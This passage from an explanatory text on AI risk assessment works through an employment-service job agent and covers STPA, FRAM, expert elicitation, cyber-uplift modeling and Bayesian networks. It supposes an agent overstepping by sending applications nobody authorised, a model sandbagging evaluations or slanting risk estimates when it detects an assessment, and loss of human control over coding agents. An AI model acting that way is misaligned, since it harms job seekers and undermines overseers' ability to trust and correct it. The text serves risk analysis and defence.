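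The next step is to trace the pathways from the system to the harm. An assessor working forwards, as in an event tree, might start from the agent's permission to send applications. A job seeker asks whether a vacancy would suit her, and the agent treats the question as an instruction to apply. The consent check finds an old consent on file and lets the application through. The recruiter phones her manager, and she loses a promotion.

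Working backwards, as in a fault tree, the assessor starts from the lost promotion and asks how the job seeker's manager could have found out that she was looking for work. The agent might have sent an application she never approved. But the service already sends employers ranked lists of job seekers, so her own employer might post a vacancy and see her name on the list. The assessor was looking for a future harm but has found one that can occur today, because it doesn't require an agent.

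Harms can also grow or spread between steps, and Wisakanto and colleagues catalogue ways this happens. In their healthcare example, a bias in automated diagnoses adds up over many patients and spreads when other providers adopt similar models. Risk A could spread the same way. If neighbouring regions bought the service's ranking model, a candidate who ranked low in one region would probably rank low in all of them, so moving would no longer help.

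The framework covers a broad range of pathways, each in less detail than a specialist would give, because Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The search also depends on how completely the system is described, which is a problem for general-purpose AI. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that such systems can do tasks nobody specifically trained them to do. Assessors therefore struggle to foresee how people will use or misuse them, and who will be exposed. If the service builds its agent on a general-purpose model, its list of capabilities will include only those that somebody thought to write down.

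### When every part works

Suppose a job seeker withdraws her consent one morning. The service copies its consent records to the agent only once a night, so that afternoon the agent still has the old list and applies for a job in her name. The web form recorded her decision, the nightly copy ran on time, and the consent check correctly compared the application with the list it had. As with Risk A, a part-by-part analysis would find no failure.

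Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this type. The analyst treats safety as a matter of control and first lists the losses that nobody will accept and the states of the system that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls what. At the service, job seekers give and withdraw consent, staff set the agent's limits and can suspend it, and the agent sends applications. Information such as logs and complaints flows back the other way. The analyst then takes each control action in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four standard possibilities, shown here for an order from staff to suspend the agent:

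| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Complaints go to a mailbox that the manager with the authority to suspend does not read |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | Staff suspend the agent an hour before a deadline, and applications that people wanted never go out |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent has already passed the weekend's applications to the mail server |
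| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent starts again after a routine reboot, before anyone has found the cause |

For each unsafe action, the analyst writes scenarios for how it could happen. The order might be late because monitoring is slow, or because a rule requires two managers to agree and one is on holiday. Neither scenario involves a broken part, and both suggest something the service can change before the upgrade.

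Analysts can apply a variant called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) before a system exists, so it suits risks that do not yet apply. They read the documents that describe how the system is supposed to work and look for missing controllers, unassigned duties and poor coordination. For example, if the service's upgrade plan allows the IT department to widen the agent's permissions but names nobody who may narrow them, an assessor can find the gap months before the agent exists.

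In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a harder case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that develops it. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. They set aside fault trees and event trees, which assume a clear triggering event, because people might lose control gradually. They also decided against a numerical model, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no data for estimating a rate.

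For STECA, Carlucci and colleagues described a generic developer using published safety frameworks, reports on individual models and existing law. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents covered technical barriers and monitoring in fair detail but had much less on who was responsible for what. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting the agent, had no named person or body to carry them out. One controller could expand the agent's deployment, but none had the authority to reduce it. These gaps are in the published record, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned the duties internally without saying so.

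STPA showed how an order to stop the agent could come too late even when the person responsible had recognised the need for it. The organisation's procedure might take too long, or the warning might sit in a queue. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either problem, because both arise between the agent and the people who supervise it.

STPA is less helpful when controls weaken slowly. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used a third technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts ask how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to a hazard. One of the four patterns they describe develops over months. Staff grant exceptions, drop alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so the controls weaken together. In another pattern,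 a new model arrives overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

The employment service could drift in the same way. If staff check 200 of the agent's applications each week, they check 10% when it sends 2,000 a week but only 1% once it sends 20,000, although nobody has changed the rule.

Carlucci and colleagues present the hazards they found as candidates for investigation. They worked from public documents, which describe how a company intends to operate, and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. They declined to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood because that would have required data from inside a company. Other analysts would probably draw the control diagram differently and find other hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are trying to do their work properly, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring.

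For Risk A, STPA would show that nobody at the service receives figures on how visible each group is, so nobody could correct a decline. This is useful, but the analyst would still not know whether visibility is declining, or how fast.

### Changes that come from outside

An assessor who studies only the system and the plans for it will miss changes that other people make. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of such changes in research, new products, draft laws and incidents elsewhere. The search can be quite specific for risks that do not yet apply, because each has a list of unmet preconditions that the assessor can look for news about. In 2023, ISO published guidelines on emerging risks, ISO/TS 31050, to complement ISO 31000.

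Wisakanto and colleagues suggest several sources for such a search, including collections of AI incidents and lists of hazards from fields with more experience of risk assessment. Cybersecurity specialists, for example, maintain a catalogue of attack techniques that includes phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts. By adapting that entry to AI, an assessor could identify the risk of a system writing deceptive messages tailored to each victim. At the employment service, the equivalent might be a fake vacancy posted to collect personal data from the agent's applications.

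Scenario writing turns the signs of change found by scanning into situations an assessor can analyse. One simple procedure is to choose two uncertain developments that would matter a great deal and describe what would happen under each combination. The service might choose whether employers will start to filter applications automatically and whether private companies will offer their own agents, which gives four scenarios. In the two with private agents, a job seeker's own software could log in to the service's website and send applications there, even if the service had cancelled its upgrade.

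This changes the assessment of Risk B. The assessor had recorded the missing precondition as a permission that the service could grant or withhold, but part of it depends on what other companies sell and on whether the website can distinguish a person from a program. Reviewing the aspects of the service's own agent would not have revealed this, because the agent in this scenario belongs to someone else.

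Scanning mostly finds what other people have already published. It may find a widely discussed danger many times and miss a neglected one entirely, so the number of mentions is a poor measure of a risk's size. Scenarios can mislead because added detail makes a story easier to believe, even though each added event makes it less likely. If a scenario needs three developments and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a one-in-eight chance. The assessor should therefore use scenarios to find pathways to harm and estimate their likelihood later.

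### What the people affected know

People who live with a system's decisions often know things its designers do not. Kondor and colleagues describe a British case from 2020 that shows how useful this knowledge can be and how little effect it may have.

The UK cancelled that year's school exams because of COVID-19, but students still needed grades to apply for university places and jobs. Teachers could predict the grades, but their initial predictions would have given the top grade, A*, to 13.9% of students, compared with 7.7% previously. The exams regulator, Ofqual, wanted grades to be comparable across schools and years, so it had schools rank their students in each subject. Its algorithm then combined these rankings with data on past performance to predict the grades.

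Ofqual assessed the model by checking it against the results of earlier students, looking for bias in the outcome in order to reduce it, and holding a public consultation. Respondents objected that the ranking showed the order of students but not how far apart they were, and that schools could not give two equally good students the same rank. They also said there was no good way to combine the judgements of several teachers who shared a year group. Another comment was that a grade below what a student would have achieved does more harm than one above it, whereas Ofqual was concerned with errors in both directions.

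The schools still had to submit rankings. According to Kondor and colleagues, about 40% of students then received at least one grade lower than they could reasonably have expected. That figure alone does not show that the algorithm was unfair, since it was partly meant to correct generous predictions, and any model of this kind makes errors about individuals. Stronger evidence is that the errors clustered by postcode, and schools in disadvantaged areas did disproportionately badly. Students at private schools benefited most from an overall rise in top grades. The algorithm also did not treat everyone alike, because teachers' predictions stood where a subject had too few students for the statistics.

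The case supports consulting the people affected, because respondents identified real weaknesses before any student received a grade. But Ofqual kept the ranking anyway, so a consultation can find a problem without preventing it. It is much less certain that more participation would have prevented the harm. The objections that Kondor and colleagues report concern the ranking and the direction of errors, not the pattern by area that appeared later. Kondor and colleagues think that the effects were hard to judge from a written consultation, and that students, parents and teachers might have recognised them by experimenting with a simulation. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this case.

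Their proposed improvement is the competency group, a small group of laypeople and experts from different fields who study a problem together over a long period. The idea comes from a British community that flooded often and opposed the official flood protection plan. Researchers worked with residents, who reconsidered the risks from their own point of view and used the underlying flood models directly. The group designed a different plan that relied heavily on storing water upstream and became popular in the region.

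Kondor and colleagues argue that a competency group gets its legitimacy from its process, in which members explore the risks that matter to them and possible remedies, so the group does not have to be statistically representative of the population. The process needs skilled facilitation and can take a long time, so they would reserve it for systems of large scale and scope. They also suggest that mixed groups from outside an organisation could carry out adversarial assessments of its systems.

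The residents in the flood case had seen the water, an advantage that participants in an AI assessment may lack. Nobody has yet experienced Risk B, but job seekers can still tell the assessor that recruiters phone their current managers, or that some of them share an email account with a relative, and either fact could change a pathway. Risk A is harder to assess because people in the affected group may notice that they get fewer interviews, but they can't see the lists that left them out. The group would need figures from the service as well as its members' experience.

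### Which possibilities deserve analysis

Together, these methods can produce far more scenarios than anyone has time to analyse. For example, an agent's letter might offend the owner of a firm, who complains to a minister, who mishandles the affair and brings down the government. This is possible, so the assessor needs a reason for excluding it that would not also exclude Risk B.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines what it calls mere possibility arguments in the debate over nanotechnology. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B would be bad, and so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B would be good, and so people should do A. Critics of nanotechnology warned of devices for mind control, while enthusiasts promised devices that would clear blocked arteries. Each side saw clearly how uncertain the other's predictions were.

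Hansson acknowledges that people can construct an unlimited number of such arguments, so they could be used to justify any fear. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. He concludes that a possibility of this general kind should play no part in most decisions unless there is reason to think it more credible for one option than another.

He does accept some arguments from mere possibility. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it might be loaded. There is no evidence that it is, but the visitor would be foolish to ignore the warning, because he could die and heeding it only means giving up a joke.

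Hansson describes two mistakes in such arguments. One is to consider only the possibilities that others have already raised, which is a constant danger in horizon scanning. The other is to collect possibilities that support a view one already holds. He proposes two tests against these mistakes, and both require searching for counterarguments.

In the test of alternative effects, the assessor looks for an opposite result of the same action. The original argument fails if this result is at least as plausible and important as the original one. Hansson's example is an insect-sized flying robot that an army might use for attack. The army might equally use it to gather intelligence, and if reliable intelligence makes war less likely, the robot could reduce the danger. Hansson leaves open which side would win this argument, but the test is still useful because both sides have to state their assumptions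 about what causes wars.

In the test of alternative causes, an assessor checks whether the same harm could occur without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between people with access to it and those without. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do this, including whichever one would be funded instead. The gap is therefore a poor argument against nanotechnology in particular.

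This second test needs care with harms that build up. If every new technology widens the gap a little, the argument fails against each one separately, and nobody assesses the total. The test shows only that the harm is no reason to prefer one technology to another, not that the harm is small. Before dismissing Risk A because human placement officers also overlook minority candidates, someone would have to show that the officers' habits reinforce themselves as strongly as the loop in Risk A does.

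*What's the worst case?* (Betz, 2010) examines the related question of how to justify a claim that something is possible. For some systems, including the global climate, forecasters have no reliable probabilities and can say only what might happen. The standard they use for possibility affects which scenario counts as the worst case. Under a strict standard, a scenario counts as possible only once somebody has shown that it fits everything known about the system. The worst case may then be too mild, because nobody has yet examined the more serious scenarios. A permissive standard treats every scenario as possible until somebody shows that it conflicts with what is known, so the worst case is limited mainly by the assessor's imagination.

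An assessor can avoid choosing between the standards by sorting scenarios into three groups: shown to be possible, ruled out, and unresolved. Before the upgrade, Risk B probably belongs in the third group. It moves to the first if a test agent using dummy accounts prepares an application that nobody requested and the consent check passes it. One such result is enough to show that Risk B can happen, but not to estimate how often it will.

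Analysing remote possibilities also takes time that could go to current problems. *Neuroethics for fantasyland or for the clinic* argues that unrealistic scenarios have taken up attention in medical ethics that could have gone to problems in the treatment and care of patients. It recommends refuting such scenarios by combining science and argument analysis. The employment service has a limited number of staff, so spending a week on the possible fall of the government would leave them less time to work on consent records.

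For everyday use, the assessor can reduce all this to three requirements. Someone must be able to explain, step by step, how the system would lead to the harm. The scenario's preconditions must be listed, so that others can check which are unmet and what would cause them to be met. There must be no opposite scenario that is equally plausible and important.

Risk B meets all three requirements. Its mechanism runs from a misread question to a phone call with a manager, and its main unmet precondition is an agent with permission to send. An unauthorised application could instead land her a wonderful job, but she could have had the same chance by agreeing to the application, so this hardly makes up for the risk to her current job. The story about the government has a mechanism of sorts, but it fails the third requirement because nothing suggests that the agent is more likely to bring the government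 down than to save it from some other scandal.

A less fanciful worry is that agents will leave people unable to look for work themselves. The mechanism would be lack of practice, and the precondition is that most job seekers rely on an agent for years. But people might also learn from the well-written applications the agent shows them. Without evidence either way, the assessor can set this scenario aside for now and return to it if a study finds job-search skills declining among users of such agents.

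The requirements apply only to harms that nobody has observed. If job seekers began to complain about something that no one at the service could explain, the lack of a mechanism would not justify ignoring them. The assessor can also relax the requirements when the possible harm is very large and a check takes little effort, as with the pistol. Hansson's signs that an uncertainty is serious include novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance.

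His tests are also narrower than the assessor's task, because they show only whether a possibility counts for or against an option. A large benefit may outweigh Risk B when the service is deciding whether to build the agent, but if the service builds it, it must still stop applications that nobody authorised.

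## Estimating the likelihood of an event with no record

The assessor has a plausible mechanism for Risk B but cannot estimate its probability from the service's record. If the assessor asked colleagues how likely the agent is to harm someone, their answers would mainly reflect how they feel about agents. It helps to divide the question into smaller ones, because there is evidence on some of them.

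### A chain of conditional steps

The assessor first describes the event exactly enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. For Risk B, the event could be that, within a year of the planned upgrade date, an application that the agent sent without authority causes somebody serious harm, such as losing a job. This takes four steps, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have occurred:

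P(event) = P(deployed) × P(oversteps | deployed) × P(not caught | oversteps) × P(serious harm | not caught)

The vertical bar means "given that". The table gives invented figures for each step.

| Step | Probability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The service deploys the agent with permission to send | 0.6 | The budget, and how many earlier upgrades went live on time |
| The agent tries to apply for someone without authority | 0.3 | Trial runs in which it prepares applications that nobody sends |
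| The consent check and the staff fail to stop it | 0.2 | Unauthorised applications that testers plant among real ones |
| Serious harm follows | 0.1 | What recruiters and placement officers have seen |

The product is 0.0036, or 0.36%, which is about one chance in 280.

The first factor is the probability that the service deploys the agent, which is the unmet precondition. Once the service deploys it, that probability becomes 1 and the estimate rises to 0.6%. Managers deciding whether to deploy the agent need the 0.6% estimate, because the chance that they decide against deployment does not make the agent safer.

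The chain allows for only one attempt. If the agent overstepped ten times in the year, and each attempt had an independent 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of getting through and doing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An assessor who expects repeated attempts therefore has to estimate how many there will be.

Deciding how finely to split the chain takes judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, since small steps are easier to judge and show where a pathway is hardest to complete. But a very fine chain describes one specific route and misses others that an expert would have included in a broader estimate. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, so that the product of their estimates describes no event that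 could happen. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that help but aren't necessary, and avoid steps that would fail in the same way as an earlier one.

Other routes to the same harm raise its total probability. For example, a job seeker's own software might send an unauthorised application through the service's website. If this had a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the service's agent, the probability of serious harm from at least one of the two routes would be 1 − (1 − 0.0036) × (1 − 0.005), or 0.86%. Analysts can also add a "leak" term for routes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple, which makes their estimates somewhat too low.

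### Asking experts for the missing numbers

For steps without data, the assessor can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. An ordinary meeting is a poor substitute because people tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear or the number given by the most senior person.

The Delphi method avoids this by collecting estimates privately over several rounds and showing the group the results between rounds. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts receive background material and a precise question. For each quantity, they privately give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Asking for the limits separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss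 their reasons and privately revise their estimates, and the facilitator combines the revised estimates.

Discussion helps mainly by showing why estimates differ. Suppose a developer at the employment service puts the chance of overstepping at 0.1 and a placement officer puts it at 0.5. They might discover that the developer assumed every job seeker would give clear instructions, while the officer was thinking of people who write "anything would be better than this job". Averaging the original estimates would have hidden this information, which the developer lacked.

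Murray and colleagues also give their experts calibration exercises. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the ranges they give with 90% confidence contain the true value. People who know a subject well have often had little practice at this.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method among the methods rigorous enough for this work. Cooke's method, also called the classical model, weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions. The facilitator knows the answers to these questions, but the experts do not, and they respond with ranges. An expert gains weight if the ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. Experts whose ranges are badly calibrated can receive no weight.

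The weights can change the estimate considerably. If three experts put the chance of overstepping at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, equal weights give 0.3. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.2, and the estimate for Risk B falls from 0.36% to 0.24%. Unequal weights improve the estimate only if the experts who do better on the calibration questions also do better on the real one. For a new kind of agent, the facilitator will struggle to find similar enough questions with known answers. A later section examines how accurate experts have been.

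Averaging the experts' estimates for each step separately can also lose information. Suppose an optimist gives the last three steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and a pessimist gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. The averages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, as in the original chain, so the overall probability is again 0.36%. Calculating each expert's whole chain first gives 0.03% for the optimist and 1.35% for the pessimist, which average to 0.69%. This procedure is better because someone who is right to be pessimistic about one step is probably right about the others too. It also shows how much the experts disagree.

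### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues combine these elements into a six-step method for estimating how much AI increases a risk. Uplift, the usual term for this increase, is the rise in a probability, frequency or harm that access to an AI system causes, compared with no access. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

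The analysts classify attacks by attacker, target and type. This can produce hundreds of combinations (560 in one version), so they keep only those that are realistic, are common in past data and could plausibly benefit from AI. The cyber application has nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

**Building the model.** For each scenario, the analysts estimate four factors:

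expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They then split the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving from one machine to another.

Analysts use past incidents, police reports and security firms' figures to estimate the baseline, which is how much damage such attacks do when attackers get no real help from AI. An expert then reviews the estimate. To test one reviewer, the analysts secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, although the test involved only one person.

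For each factor, the analysts need an indicator, which is something measurable about an AI system that bears on that factor. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios partly depend on.

**Estimating uplift.** Experts see a benchmark task, assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate each factor for attackers who have that system. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from benchmark performance to risk. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for a single factor, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware. Eleven of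 the twenty invited experts took part, and their answers suggested an uplift of 5–10% from the models of the time.

**Combining the estimates.** The analysts turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is

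μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. If the most likely number of criminal groups is 20 and the range runs from 10 to 90, the mean is 30. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value at random for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses the answers of only one expert, for the reason given above.

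The same simulation would give a range for Risk B. Suppose the assessor is as unsure of each step as someone who had seen ten cases of it, with six deployments in ten, three oversteps in ten, and so on. The mean result is still 0.36%, but the median is about 0.2%, and 90% of results lie between roughly 0.01% and 1.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a few draws combine several high values.

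With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated damage in the cyber application was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase with the 2025 systems, which the estimators attributed to better personalised emails and faster research on victims. AI did not clearly help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. No single one of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios.

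Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The estimators argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. Some estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the PERT example, suppose an estimator thinks that AI raises the most likely number of groups from 20 to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 30. The mean drops from 30 to 22, although the estimator expected an increase. So at least part of the decline probably comes from how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

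Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they consider more useful for comparisons. Their models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and do not include new defences. The estimates of rare, enormous losses are probably too low, because the experts gave ranges for average damage rather than for the worst single attack.

The method does not suit every risk in the service's register. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as bias or labour market disruption, so Risk A is outside its scope. It is also difficult to apply to attacks that do not yet occur. The baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so an expert has to supply an absolute number. Risk B has the same problem, and its assessor would also need an indicator of whether an agent respects limits,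 which a hacking benchmark does not measure.

### Language models in place of experts

The main drawback of this method is the amount of expert time it takes. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert could have to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and the process took weeks or months even with shortcuts. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds.

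In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These differences multiply, so the human estimate of the total uplift could be more than ten times the model's, despite the close agreement on probabilities.

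The language model also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although its instructions said the AI could do both. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Nobody knows which group's estimates were closer to the truth, because there is no recorded outcome to compare them with.

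Five invented experts are also not worth five people. If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging five independent estimates reduces the variance by 80%, but only by 8% if the estimates have a correlation of 0.9. Answers from one language model under five names are likely to be highly correlated, and in the study they varied less than the human answers. An assessor who mistook this narrow spread for agreement among experts would be overconfident.

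A more basic objection is that the procedure is circular, because it uses AI to estimate the risks of AI. Jackson and colleagues report this concern from workshop participants and authors, and it covers two problems. An estimator may share blind spots with the system under assessment because it learned from similar data. A more capable estimator might also detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers.

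Shared blind spots seem the more immediate worry for the employment service. If its agent tends to read "would this job suit me?" as an instruction to apply, a closely related model may interpret the question the same way and give overstepping a low probability. Using a model from another developer would help somewhat. Calibration questions would help more, because the correct answers do not come from any AI system. However, they would not reveal an estimator that answered honestly only when the stakes were low.

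Language models still have some uses despite this objection. They can go through hundreds of steps quickly, give reasons that a person can check, and show which estimates people should spend time on. Jackson and colleagues also note that few human experts understand both AI and the relevant field. But they consider the models' accuracy unproven, even when the answers are coherent, and suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight. For Risk B, the service could reasonably let a language model suggest reasons why the agent might overstep, but rely on tests and people for the 0.3 figure.

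### When the steps share a cause

As with the two safeguards on the nightly import, multiplying probabilities that the assessor measured separately is correct only if the steps are independent. The 0.36% figure relies on this assumption, and none of these procedures automatically removes it.

The assessor gives a probability of 0.3 to a hard-to-supervise state, in which far more job seekers use the agent than the service planned for and staff can no longer follow what it does. In this state, the agent encounters more unusual instructions and oversteps more often. Staff check a smaller share of its work, so they miss more. A mistake also continues longer before anyone stops it, so it is more likely to do serious harm.

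| | Hard to supervise (0.3) | Otherwise (0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent oversteps | 0.8 | 0.086 | 0.3 |
| Nobody catches it | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| Serious harm follows | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.144 | 0.000035 | 0.043 |

The average for each step is unchanged, but the probability of all three is now 0.043, compared with 0.006 from multiplying the averages. Multiplying 0.043 by the 0.6 for deployment gives 2.6% for Risk B, about seven times the original estimate.

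The difference arises because each step is evidence about the next. Before anything goes wrong, the chance of the hard-to-supervise state is 30%. If the agent oversteps, that chance rises to 80%, because overstepping is much more common in that state. If nobody then catches the mistake, it rises to 99%. The correct probabilities for the chain are therefore 0.3 for overstepping, 0.49 for not being caught after overstepping, and 0.30 for serious harm after that. Multiplying these by the 0.6 gives the same 2.6%.

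The simulation's range did not show this, since it ended at about 1.3%. The simulation allowed for error in each probability but still drew the steps independently. By the same reasoning as for the import safeguards, the averages alone are consistent with any value from zero to 6%.

Almost all of the 2.6% comes from the hard-to-supervise state, so safeguards that target it would help most. Halving the rate at which staff miss mistakes in that state would nearly halve the risk, while halving it in normal conditions would barely change the estimate. A rule that limits the number of users to what staff can supervise might reduce the risk even more.

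In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given success in the previous one. This works if the experts account for what that success reveals about the attacker and the target, which is difficult to do in one's head. Some dependence remains regardless. For example, a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but the models do not link the two.

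Errors in testing can also be a shared cause. If evaluators miss some of what an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately performs below its ability, every estimate that relies on their results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor in a model that included it. Adding more scenarios would not cancel the error, because it lowers the estimates for all of them.

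### Bayesian networks and orders of magnitude

A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause, the hard-to-supervise state, as a node with an arrow to each of the three steps that depend on it. The chain for Risk B needed four probabilities, whereas the network needs eight: one for deployment, one for the state, and two for each of the other steps. Evidence about one node also updates the probabilities of the others. For example, if staff could establish that the agent had never overstepped in its first year, the probability of the hard-to-supervise state would fall from 30% to 9%.

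Jackson and colleagues propose such networks for deciding when an AI system's contribution to cyber risk has become intolerable. They want to combine test results, past incidents, expert opinion and defences in one model, and to revise it as conditions change. An expert's estimate can be weighted as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert believes that the service's safeguards miss 20% of unauthorised applications, and this estimate has a weight of ten cases. It counts as two misses in ten. If testers then plant 40 unauthorised applications and the safeguards miss four, the combined figure is six misses in fifty, or 12%.

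That update would be misleading if the testers worked only on quiet days. The 12% would then be a better estimate for normal conditions than for overloaded ones, and the network should use it only for normal conditions. Someone has to check for this, because the calculation runs the same way whether or not the evidence fits the conditions.

Networks also take more work to build as they grow. A node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, which is 32 for five causes and 1,024 for ten. Analysts often simplify by treating every step as a success or a failure, but this loses partial successes. Jackson and colleagues warn that a network goes out of date unless someone reviews its structure as well as its numbers. They add that some available data is biased, since a company that sells protection against phishing has a reason to describe phishing as a large threat.

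Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates. The main difference is that they follow particular attacks in detail and estimate the yearly damage, which suits a harm with identifiable actors, separate steps and some historical data. Jackson and colleagues' approach suits a risk with several interacting causes that an organisation intends to monitor for years. Their approach would be a poor use of the service's time if nobody had the job of updating the network after the upgrade.

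When evidence is too thin for a more exact estimate, the assessor can estimate orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend wide bands of likelihood and severity for new or rare events, because a precise probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Murray and colleagues describe the approach as multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows.

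If the estimated probability of each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in either direction. Independent errors usually cancel in part, so a factor of about nine is more typical, but the assessor cannot count on this cancellation if the errors share a cause.

Bands make it harder to overlook how large the uncertainty is, though they do not solve the problem of dependence. The two estimates for Risk B fall on either side of 1%, so a careful assessor would enter "0.1% to 10%" and note that the estimate depends mainly on whether the steps share a cause. This is probably enough for a first pass through a long register. The service can then build a small network for the few risks where a sevenfold difference in the estimate could change what it does.

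### Measuring one link by experiment

Sometimes an experiment can replace an expert's guess for one step. Biology is a good example because the guesses there are controversial. Language models do better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people carry out dangerous work. But answering questions about a procedure is different from physically completing it. Most earlier studies of actual laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

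Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a language model may be more skilled or determined than those who do not. The researchers registered their plan in advance, fixed the statistical analysis before they knew who was in which group, and had the results judged independently. The completion rate for the laboratory work was 5.2% among participants with access to language models and 6.6% among those without.

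The trial found no sign that access helped novices complete the work, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect. Each group had about 76 people, so those percentages correspond to roughly four and five people. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the true effect could have been anything from a large reduction to nearly a tripling. The trial is much stronger evidence against a tenfold increase. An analyst who had assumed a tenfold increase for these models based on their test scores would have to revise that estimate.

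The result also applies to only one step in causing an outbreak. A person would still need the intention, the materials and a way to spread the organism, and AI might affect each of these differently. A trial with novices also does not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

The trial's main limitation now is its age. Participants used models from mid-2025, and later models are more capable, so the 5.2% cannot serve as an estimate for people using AI today. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks partly because evidence from an uplift trial applies to particular models and quickly becomes obsolete. A benchmark costs less to repeat, but experts must then guess how its scores translate into success in a laboratory, which is the step the trial measured. The 6.6% for people without language models should remain useful for longer, and researchers can repeat the design with newer systems.

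The employment service could run a much smaller experiment to test the assumption that matters most for Risk B. Testers would prepare 200 sessions in which the agent tries to send an unauthorised application to a dummy employer. They would randomly assign 100 to normal conditions and 100 to a simulated overload, then count how many attempts get past both the consent check and the staff. If overload makes no difference, about 20 should get through in each group. If the shared-cause figures are right, about 3 should get through in normal conditions and 60 under overload. These results are far enough apart to distinguish easily with 100 sessions per group. The experiment would not measure how often the real service will be overloaded, so the 0.3 probability of overload would still have to come from forecasts of demand and staffing.

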